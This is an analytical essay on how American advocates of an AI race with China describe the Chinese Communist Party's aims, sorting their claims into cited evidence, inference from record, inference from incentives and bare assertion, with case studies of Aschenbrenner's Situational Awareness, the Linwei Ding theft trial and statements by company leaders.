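# How Western advocates of an AI race describe the Chinese Communist Party's aims, and what evidence they give

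## The texts and what they ask Washington to do

Since 2017, and most insistently in 2024 and 2025, some American technologists, executives and government advisers have urged the United States to develop artificial intelligence faster to stay ahead of China. Their case rests partly on what China can build and partly on their view of the Chinese Communist Party, which directs the Chinese state. They say the Party seeks dominance, cares little whether AI is safe, and would not keep an agreement.

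The confidence of these claims does not always match the evidence for them. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 19, 2024) is a national program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The commissioners modeled it on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, 2024). But in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the 793-page report uses the term AGI only where the commissioners urge Americans to build it.

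### Who wrote what, and for whom

The main texts, in order of date:

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published Situational Awareness, a series of essays that soon found readers in Washington. He wants the government to lock down the AI companies against Chinese spying, keep the largest computing clusters on American soil, and bring the companies into work with the military and the intelligence agencies.
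- 2024 and 2025: company leaders wrote for the public and for the White House. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is a guide to these texts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in a 2024 essay that a group of allied countries build quickly while denying rivals the key chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, bought a full page of *The Washington Post* in January 2025 to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." OpenAI asked the administration for faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules, and gave China as a reason each time.
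- November 2024: all twelve members of the commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000, approved the report with the AGI recommendation. Its audience is Congress. Besides the program itself, the commissioners want multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for the goods involved, the Pentagon's highest priority mark for suppliers.
- April 2025: Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, explained to officials how a government-backed project might work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, had already written a report on AI risk for the State Department.

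Some of these writers want Washington to do more than go faster. Harris and Harris conducted more than 100 interviews, including with special forces operators, lab researchers and former intelligence officers, and conclude that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, faster American research would help China at least as much as it helped the United States. Until the labs are secure, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose." They would therefore delay China's progress and secure the labs before pushing ahead. They also want to keep the option of not building the most powerful systems if nobody can control them. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the United States can give up some of it, for instance by taking a six-month delay for safety work at a critical moment.

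The advocates also disagree about what counts as winning. Several officials in the second Trump administration doubt that AGI is close. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, took winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack." That is a contest over diffusion, the spread of existing AI through industry and government. Proof that Beijing was racing to AGI would therefore greatly strengthen the commissioners' case but do little for Sacks's.

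### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." Lovely points out in Obsolete that these are two different thresholds. The higher one is close to what other authors call superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field. A Chinese company that hopes to automate office work may fairly say it is pursuing AGI in the weaker sense, but that is almost no evidence about whether anyone in Beijing wants a machine that could overpower the United States.

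The stakes of the race come from the idea of decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to let one state overpower all others, including nuclear powers. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems will help build the next, and progress will speed up sharply. The leading country would then have billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could do decades of military research in a few years. He illustrates the value of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000.

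He then extends the argument to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop any remaining missiles. He thinks that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a lead of months might be enough.

All of this is a forecast about technology, and Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow it down. The forecast contains no evidence about China, but it affects how people interpret Chinese motives, since any government that believed it would have reason to race and to fear its rival.

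Washington's main tool so far has been export controls on chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized processors or more. American firms such as Nvidia design the best of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the commissioners' report, says that the controls have cut China's access to high-end chips but have also spurred Beijing to spend more on its own chip industry. It adds that Chinese firms can still rent restricted chips through cloud services abroad, since renting them involves no export.

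### Where the theme came from

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense circles took notice at once, and the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. That same year, according to a *New Yorker* account that Transformer repeats, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Technology companies also used the theme against regulators. A photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology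 companies, traces how institutions took up what had been an occasional talking point. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari founded a private successor with the same goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), addressed to the president, is about how to win the competition for AGI, and its notes cite the 2017 Chinese plan.

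### Three claims about Beijing, and a fourth that is easier to prove

One claim is that Beijing is determined to dominate. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen named "China wins global dominance" as the greatest risk of AI. A second claim is that Beijing is careless about safety. Aschenbrenner raises this only as a possibility, writing that if the Chinese are willing to be less cautious, they could get to superintelligence first. The third claim is that Beijing acts in bad faith. Harris and Harris write that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously.

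Each claim is a reason to reject a different alternative to racing. If Beijing does not seek dominance, coming second would be bad for the United States but bearable. If Beijing worries about safety, an American slowdown need not give the lead to a reckless rival. And if Beijing would keep an agreement, both countries could slow down together. An advocate might well be right about one claim and wrong about the other two.

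The texts make a much stronger case on a separate question, whether China can compete. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner points out that Chinese factories already make fairly advanced chips, and that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. He expects China to get the algorithms it lacks through espionage. This is a serious case about capability, and to his credit he does not present it as evidence of the Party's intentions. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," he writes. He also writes "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI," which implies that it had not yet done so in June 2024.

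In January 2025, within days of the announcement of Stargate, an OpenAI data center venture, China announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. Harris and Harris put this at about $275 billion by purchasing power, compared with the commonly reported $137 billion, and suggest that it "could be viewed as a first decisive move" toward a national superintelligence strategy. That reading is possible, but a government that wanted AI in its factories and hospitals, and had no interest in superintelligence, would also need many data centers.

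Their other, more relevant evidence concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests in January 2025. The company reportedly made some employees hand in their passports, and prospective investors had to go through the provincial Party committee first. This suggests that officials regard DeepSeek as a national asset, but what they want from it is still unclear.

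### Four kinds of support

A claim about what Beijing wants may have any of four kinds of support. The examples in the table are made up, and all support the conclusion that Beijing would use AI to dominate other countries.

| Kind of support | What stands behind the claim | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | A source that bears directly on the intention | "The Politburo resolved in March to reach AGI first and dictate terms abroad; see the minutes in the appendix." |
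| Inference from record | The Party's conduct in other matters | "A Party that crushed Hong Kong will use AI to crush its neighbors." |
| Inference from incentives | What any state in Beijing's position would have reason to do | "Any great power that could disarm its rivals with AI would do it, and China is a great power." |
| Bare assertion | Neither a source nor an argument | "Beijing will use AI to rule the world." |

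Helberg's remark, as Reuters printed it, comes with no evidence. Harris and Harris infer from past conduct that Beijing can't be trusted, but their evidence is mixed. Their first example is Russia's violation of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which concerns another country's conduct. Their second is China's nuclear build-up, together with a vast underground command complex near Beijing. No treaty caps the size of China's arsenal, so the build-up does not show that Beijing broke an agreement. They also say that Chinese diplomats refuse even to discuss the build-up, which seems to me more telling, since any agreement on AI would need some kind of inspection.

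Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because breakout would be too tempting, meaning that one party could secretly leave the agreement and gain a lead before the other could respond. This is an inference from incentives and does not depend on anything specific to the Chinese government, so if it is sound, it is also a reason to doubt American promises.

### Inference when a government is secretive

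It would be a mistake to discard every claim that lacks cited evidence, because governments do not usually disclose their secret weapons programs. The Manhattan Project was secret, and so was Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. Beijing is also more closed than most governments, and the commissioners complain in the *2024 Report to Congress* that it systematically restricts access even to financial and economic data. The absence of a published Chinese plan for superintelligence is therefore weaker evidence that no plan exists than it would be in a more open country. The public report also may not contain everything the commissioners knew, because they received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex.

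Conduct supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The crackdown in Hong Kong is excellent evidence that the Party will not tolerate organized opposition in territory it governs. It is only weak evidence about the Party's plans for AI, because the Party would probably have acted the same way if it had no such plans. An order to gather the country's best chips at one site under military command would be much stronger evidence about those plans, because there is no reason for such an order under ordinary industrial policy.

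Advocates can also rely too much on secrecy to explain a lack of evidence. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI program, told Axios (2025) that he had advised his colleagues to "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This may be a sensible rule for planning, but it is no reason to believe that China is ahead or racing, since no observation could count against it. In Obsolete, Lovely recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

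Everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officials to hardware specialists, agreed that the United States could not conceal the energy use of a superintelligence project from its adversaries. China would presumably face the same problem with a project of the same size. American analysts who found one would learn how much computing power Beijing was assembling, but they would still have to infer its purpose.

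## Aschenbrenner's account of the Party

Jacobin, in *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), credits Aschenbrenner with "a road map for a new Cold War with China." The title of his chapter on the subject, "The Free World Must Prevail," fits that reputation. But he claims less about the Party in it than a reader might expect. His argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever leads in it a decisive advantage.
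2. China can compete, by building more power plants and data centers than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.
3. The Party will mobilize the country once it "wakes up to AGI."
4. A dictator who had superintelligence could make his own rule permanent and impose his will on other countries.
5. The United States must therefore win, and by a healthy margin.

The Party's intentions matter to Aschenbrenner's argument only for the mobilization and for what the dictator does afterward. The rest of the argument is about technology and industry, which he covers in detail. In Situational Awareness he estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B, which a Chinese factory makes without the most advanced equipment, is only two to three times worse per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He thinks China could afford the difference, since chips are only part of the cost of a data center. He worries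 more about algorithms. He expects that within a few years the American lead in algorithms could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that China could wipe out this lead by theft.

Aschenbrenner argues that AI could free dictators from their dependence on soldiers and policemen, who can refuse orders or join a coup. A dictator could replace them with robots that obey him, and use loyal AI systems with near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for dissent. Aschenbrenner says he is not simply assuming that American values are better. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and that he wants to preserve the experiment and competition through which societies correct their errors. He also thinks that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power. His argument therefore requires only that nobody in China could stop the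 leader, which is much easier to establish than that the Party is unusually wicked.

### Waking up to AGI

In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that the Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet," meaning it is not yet convinced that AGI is coming and will be enormously important. A Chinese race to build AGI was therefore still a forecast when he wrote. He calls the Party's lack of conviction a "saving grace" because the Party is not yet making its most extreme efforts to steal AI secrets.

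Aschenbrenner's forecast of a Chinese AGI effort is partly a planning assumption. He writes that Americans should "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort," and he names two ways the assumption could be wrong. The Chinese government might be incompetent, or it might decide that AI threatens the Party and stifle it with regulation. A few lines later, however, he writes without qualification, "They will be a formidable adversary."

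Aschenbrenner expects American officials to grasp what is at stake as AI begins to automate software engineering and companies reach valuations of $10 trillion and build trillion-dollar clusters. By analogy, he expects these events to have the same effect on the Party. He infers this from incentives and cites no Chinese speech, plan or budget as evidence.

Events so far have given little support to the American half of the analogy. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Philipp Dubach (2026) checked the essay's forecasts against events up to May 2026. Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for AI, and the leading labs had not merged into a government project. In December 2025 President Trump even announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China, with a 25 percent charge on the sales. Two years of rapid progress did not lead to full mobilization in Washington, which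 makes it less obvious that such progress must do so in Beijing.

The test isn't over, though. Some of the events Aschenbrenner had in mind had not happened either. Dubach puts Nvidia's value at $5.2 trillion, about half the figure in the essay. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, Aschenbrenner still tells the investors in his fund to expect superintelligence within about two years.

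The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, asks what basis there is for believing that China will wake up to AI at all. He compares AI with biotechnology, where China is stricter than the United States. It sentenced He Jiankui, the first scientist to make a gene-edited baby, to three years in prison, and it treats surrogacy as a crime. Yet Western supporters of genetic enhancement have sometimes warned that China, without Christian scruples, would soon produce super babies. Hanania argues that officials rarely work out which tools would make their country powerful and instead look at what their peers are doing. He therefore doubts that Beijing would make AI a top priority without cues from Washington, and he worries that Aschenbrenner's essay might help to supply them.

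This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a rational China must see AI as people in San Francisco do, but I find it weaker as a prediction. Genetic enhancement would take decades to bring benefits, and no great power was pursuing it. By 2024 American companies were already spending heavily on AI, and China's State Council had adopted its own AI plan seven years earlier. By Hanania's own account of how governments behave, Beijing might well follow under those conditions.

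By late 2026 there were signs that Chinese views of AGI were changing. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, writes that several experts had long held that China was not AGI-pilled. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the leaders of Chinese labs now talk openly about AI that improves itself, though his impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Those reports concern companies rather than the Party, but in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". Aschenbrenner had expected that a Party that understood AGI would fear being behind above all. One article, which some readers take to be the journal's own view and not a shift in policy, cannot prove him wrong, but a government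 that comes to take AGI seriously could be frightened by something other than the Americans, such as AI itself.

### Fourteen footnotes and a list

"The Free World Must Prevail" has 14 footnotes, none of which is evidence of what the Party wants from AI. The first nine concern Chinese models, chips and know-how, including the price of an Ascend chip and whether Chinese engineers have enough practical experience to use a stolen algorithm. The other five deal with monarchy, arms control, the value of a two-year lead, luck in the Cold War and the incentive to strike first. The closest to such evidence is a remark that Chinese dependence on American open-source models now worries the Premier, but a government might want to depend less on a rival's software whatever its other aims were.

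Aschenbrenner makes his case about the Party's intentions in the main text, where he admits that he does not know them and then lists things the Party has done or says it wants. The list has no footnotes, but he also cites works by linking to them, and most of the items are easy to confirm elsewhere. It is less clear how much they have to do with AI.

| What he lists | Bearing on the Party's aims for AI |
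|---|---|
| Continued worship of Mao, whose victims he puts at 40 to 80 million | Almost none; Mao died in 1976 |
| A million Uyghurs in camps | Slight; a sign of how far the Party will go against people it distrusts |
| The crushing of a free Hong Kong | Slight, for the same reason |
| Phone tracking, DNA databases, facial recognition, citizen informants | Direct, but about control at home |
| Censorship of text messages | Direct, and again about control at home |
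| Police pressure on the families of protesters abroad | Some; the Party acts against critics outside China |
| Xi Jinping as dictator for life | Some; one man might control the technology |
| The aim of taking Taiwan by force | Indirect; Taiwan makes the best chips, but Beijing's claim is decades older than they are |
| A "China-centric world order" | Potentially strong, depending on what the phrase means |

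Aschenbrenner's factual claims are, if anything, restrained. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Assault on American Values* (2020) cites an estimate of up to 1.8 million detainees in Xinjiang, or about one in six adults from the region's Muslim minorities. WBUR (2024) reported estimates that the informants may number as many as 16 million.

Surveillance is the item most clearly connected to AI. In *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) cites a report on the areas in which the Party expanded its use of advanced AI fastest between 2023 and 2025. A summary he quotes describes China as the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. The Party would probably use better AI for more surveillance. But a government can want to use and export better AI for surveillance without wanting AGI, let alone superintelligence.

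Of the aims Aschenbrenner attributes to the Party, a world order centered on China would matter most, and he writes that the Party seeks it "explicitly." He does not quote the Party saying so, and Chinese spokesmen deny it. In The Wire China's *Zhou Bo on Whether We Should Fear China* (2025), Zhou Bo challenges his interviewer to say when or how China has tried to change the international order, though as a retired colonel in the Chinese army he could be expected to take that position.

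Aschenbrenner could have used better evidence. *Strategic Assessment 2025*, from the US National Defense University, notes that Xi dropped the established phrase "a period of strategic opportunity" from his report to the 2022 Party Congress, and describes this as a signal of "more confrontational strategic assumptions" about the outside world. The change is better evidence about foreign policy than anything about Hong Kong. But a Party that expects confrontation does not necessarily want to run the world, and the new wording has no particular connection with AI.

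### From repression at home to conduct abroad

The list is very good evidence for Aschenbrenner's fear that the Party would use superintelligence to make its hold on China permanent. A party that already tracks phones, collects DNA and recruits informants would surely do so if it could. The list is much weaker evidence for his other fear, that the Party would use superintelligence to dominate other countries.

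Governments that are brutal at home differ a great deal in how they behave abroad. Agents of Pinochet's Chile killed people in other countries, including the exiled opponent Orlando Letelier in Washington in 1976, but Chile had no plan to dominate those countries or any others. Britain had a parliament and a free press while it ruled the largest empire in history.

Much of what the Party does to its critics overseas resembles the Chilean case. In testimony to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2023), activists described harassment and retaliation around the world against people involved in the White Paper protests against Covid controls. This shows that the Party acts against critics outside its borders, but the targets are people who challenge its rule in China, so it is better described as domestic repression extended abroad. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the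 CCP go further in *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), accusing the Party of increasing its support for autocratic allies. That is some evidence about foreign policy, although great powers of every kind have supported friendly dictators.

Aschenbrenner could reply that Chile was too weak to dominate anyone, so nobody knows what Pinochet would have done with superintelligence. He could fairly add that China's restraint so far may reflect only the limits of its power. But if superintelligence would change a government's behavior that much, past conduct is a poor guide in either direction, which weakens his list as well. His argument then becomes an inference from incentives, based on a temptation he thinks almost anyone would find hard to resist, and the crimes of Mao add little to it.

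American officials had already inferred the Party's foreign aims from its nature. In a speech published by the USC US-China Institute, one official blamed a historic failure of American policy on ignoring the Party's ideology and not listening to its leaders. Listening to Party leaders is good advice, but Aschenbrenner quotes none of them on AI.

Aschenbrenner concedes that the Party might behave responsibly even with superintelligence and leave other countries alone. He does not want to bet on it, because if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all." His argument rests on the stakes, so it can work even if the Party is unlikely to seek domination. A one-in-ten chance that the Party would use superintelligence to dominate the world permanently would surely justify guarding the labs, even if the security measures slowed American research by 10%, Aschenbrenner's illustrative figure for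 the slowdown.

The possibility that Beijing seeks world domination would not justify every precaution. Aschenbrenner thinks the greatest dangers come from a tight race in which both countries throw caution aside. Precautions that tighten the race therefore add to the danger, so it matters a good deal whether the chance is one in ten or nine in ten. The list of the Party's past conduct cannot settle that, and high stakes do not make the claim about its aims more likely to be true. The essay offers advice on guarding against a possibility, not proof that Beijing seeks world domination.

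### Espionage

Aschenbrenner's evidence is stronger on espionage, where he can point to things that people in China have already done. He quotes the FBI director as saying China has a hacking operation greater than "every major nation combined." The director would have seen intelligence that the public has not, so his claim deserves some weight. But he was comparing the size of whole hacking programs, which doesn't show how much of China's hacking targets AI or what Beijing would do with the results.

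Most of the security chapter is about how weak the AI labs' defenses are. Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 would give it some hope of stopping the most capable states. An unnamed security expert estimated that even after a private crash program to improve security, China could probably steal the file containing a finished AGI if that were its top priority. Aschenbrenner also lists famous hacks, such as the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the American government, without naming the country behind each one.

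All this is evidence that Chinese agents had the opportunity to steal from AI labs, but Aschenbrenner gives less evidence that they were using it. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed job offers to nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper, which is ordinary recruiting. He also quotes Andreessen's belief that China downloads the labs' research every night, which Andreessen calls an assumption. He cites only one documented theft from an AI developer.

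#### The Google case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still employed at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded his own company. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Aschenbrenner calls the case "probably just the tip of the iceberg" and points out how easy the theft was. Ding pasted the material into Apple Notes, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, and Google did not notice at the time.

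Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors needed to show only that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. They had evidence that he had cited China's national AI policies to investors and had applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, promising to help China reach internationally competitive computing power. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets to benefit the People's Republic of China.

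On August 20, 2026, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage verdicts for lack of evidence about what Ding knew or intended, but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September he sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft: Ding's company, a Beijing investment firm called MiraclePlus, and three funds or partnerships connected with MiraclePlus.

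The Next Web, in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, concludes that the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state." That seems right to me, and it matters for Aschenbrenner's use of the case, because the espionage convictions were overturned even though prosecutors did not have to show that Beijing had ordered anything. They proved that Google was easy to steal from and that an ambitious engineer hoped to get rich in China. Beijing may still gain from such thefts without arranging them, since a talent program can reward people for what they bring home. But that is an inference about how the program works, and the trial did not establish it.

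#### The leak forecast

Ding's thefts also came too early to test Aschenbrenner's boldest prediction. In June 2024 he wrote that Americans would "leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He meant algorithms, above all the methods that would come after training larger language models on more text, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. He thought security was so poor that ordinary industrial espionage would be enough to get them, even if the Party had not yet recognized AGI's importance.

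One important set of methods did reach China in that time. Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek's R1 followed within months. In Dubach's account, DeepSeek caught up through published papers and reverse engineering, on a fraction of the American budget. He concludes that Aschenbrenner was right that the technology would spread but wrong about the route. The Next Web reports that the White House has since accused China of using another route, distillation on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. It doesn't require a spy inside the lab, so background checks on researchers wouldn't stop it.

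Dubach is a little unfair in treating the prediction as one about stolen weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Aschenbrenner thought the theft of weights would matter only later, and his deadline of 12 to 24 months applied to algorithms. The distinction matters because a stolen algorithm is very hard to trace. Aschenbrenner estimated that someone could explain the essentials of a training recipe in a one-hour call, and a Chinese lab that had received such a call would look much like one that had worked out the method itself.

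A secret leak of this kind may therefore have happened. Harris and Harris, who believe that Chinese spies are inside every leading American lab, would presumably say it did. But DeepSeek could have caught up with o1 through papers and reverse engineering alone, so its success is not evidence of a theft.

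## What company leaders and investors say about Beijing

DeepSeek's R1 model gave American company leaders a reason to write about China. The week after its release, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that controls on chip sales mattered more than ever. In March, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, told the White House in a submission on its planned AI Action Plan that R1 showed how close the contest had become. Both were adding to their companies' existing argument that democracies should lead in AI because whoever leads will shape the world's politics.

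The best version of this argument assumes only that China is an autocracy and that it could take the lead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei expects AI to greatly improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees "no strong reason" to think it will favor democracy, because better surveillance and propaganda are just what autocrats need. An early lead might also last, since AI systems can help build better ones, and no court, election or free press could restrain an autocrat who held it. In Anthropic's testimony to a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) said, "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order."

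The United States led the world in building the internet, yet Amodei notes that the technology may have helped dictators, when many people had expected it to undermine them. So a democracy can lead in a technology without deciding who benefits from it politically, unless it also keeps the technology away from autocrats. These companies propose roughly that. Amodei wants to deny China the chips, and Lehane would bar China and a few countries aligned with it from American AI systems. Denial is a more hostile policy than building faster, and it is easier to justify against a government that means harm, so the case for it depends partly on what Beijing wants.

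### What each author claims

Andreessen made the case early, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Altman published an article in *The Washington Post* in July 2024, and Ma (2024) quotes its main passages in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. Wang addressed China three times in early 2025, in a letter to President Trump that Scale AI published in January, in the March paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, and in April testimony to a House committee (Wang, 2025). He wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group. The table also includes the Gladstone AI report by Harris and Harris and a later essay by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

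| Text | Claim about Beijing | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | It sees AI purely as a means of controlling people and intends to spread that system abroad | Bare assertion |
| Altman, July 2024 | It plans to lead the world in AI by 2030; authoritarian governments would use AI to keep power and threaten others | Cited evidence for the plan; inference from incentives for the rest |
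| Amodei, October 2024 | Nothing specific about its aims; autocracies with powerful AI would repress their people and overpower others | Inference from incentives |
| Amodei, January 2025 | It would be "far more unfettered" in its aggression if it matched the United States in AI | Inference from record |
| Wang's letter, January 2025 | Nothing about its aims; it spends heavily and is catching up | None needed |
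| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | It would sabotage an American bid for dominance | Inference from incentives |
| Lehane, March 2025 | The Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Bare assertion |
| Wang, April 2025 | Xi Jinping declared plans to "dominate AI by 2030" | Cited evidence, but for a weaker claim |
| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | It has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab | Inference from record, plus unnamed interviews |
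| Amodei, January 2026 | The Party has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism | Inference from record |

### Andreessen, Altman and OpenAI

Andreessen wrote that China views AI as a mechanism for "authoritarian population control, full stop." He said Chinese leaders are quite open about this, but he quoted none of them. He expected them to export their system through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok, and he recommended Ronald Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." Plenty of evidence elsewhere shows that the Party uses AI for surveillance, but "full stop" overstates the case. Wang, who takes a hard line on China himself, told the House committee that on a visit in 2018 he saw AI used "in a variety of useful ways" as well as for surveillance and repression.

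Altman was more careful. He said the choice was between AI led by the United States and its allies and authoritarian AI, with "no third option." According to Ma, he supported this by citing Vladimir Putin's statement that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world" and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Putin governs Russia, so his remark isn't evidence of Beijing's aims. The Chinese plan does exist, and is much safer to cite than the secret "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman reportedly described to intelligence officials in 2017.

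A plan to lead the world in a technology is still weak evidence of a wish to rule the world. American documents use stronger language. Lehane opened OpenAI's submission with a line from an executive order by President Trump that makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance." (The order's phrase is "global AI dominance," as Wang quotes it; OpenAI's version omits "AI.") Most Americans would read that line as a promise about industry and security, not a program of conquest. If they are right, the Chinese plan deserves the same reading until someone produces better evidence.

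Lehane writes on the first page that the Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030," and on the third that it is determined to become the global leader by then. He gives no source for either statement. The first page's footnotes cite surveys of American parents and students and figures on who uses ChatGPT. The claim does have some basis, since he could have cited the State Council's 2017 plan.

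His claims about DeepSeek have weaker support. He calls the company "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled," but the only links on that page lead to OpenAI's policy blueprint and a Cisco blog post on security. His claim that Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over user data is better supported, but a company that must obey such demands is not necessarily run by the state. Two months earlier, Amodei had also described the company's staff as "beholden to an authoritarian government," but he called them "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology."

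Lehane also writes that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property, and he says this reflects the Party's view that violating American rights is "a feature, not a flaw." It is hard to see how he could know that, since a lab that had spent little on safety training would produce the same model regardless of the Party's views.

OpenAI has not softened its account since. In a further submission in October 2025, it referred to China's "goal to overtake the US and lead the world on AI by 2030" as a settled fact, and treated new power stations as steps toward that goal (OpenAI, 2025). China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. This gap matters a great deal for who can run data centers, but a country with China's factories would want electricity even without AI.

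### Amodei's bargain and his later list

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy," a name he takes from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it, drawing in more and more of them. Eventually even the worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991," with democracies permanently ahead.

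In this discussion Amodei mentions China by name once, to say that free trade did not liberalize it as American policymakers had expected. Yet his plan depends on China's leaders being calculating enough to accept a good offer when they are losing, which is hard to reconcile with a Party set on dominance whatever the consequences. It also requires them not to act against the coalition while it pulls ahead. Amodei says the strategy would be very difficult, but he stresses the difficulty of cooperation between companies and governments and of balancing incentives and threats. He does not discuss the possibility that China might attack the project before it succeeds.

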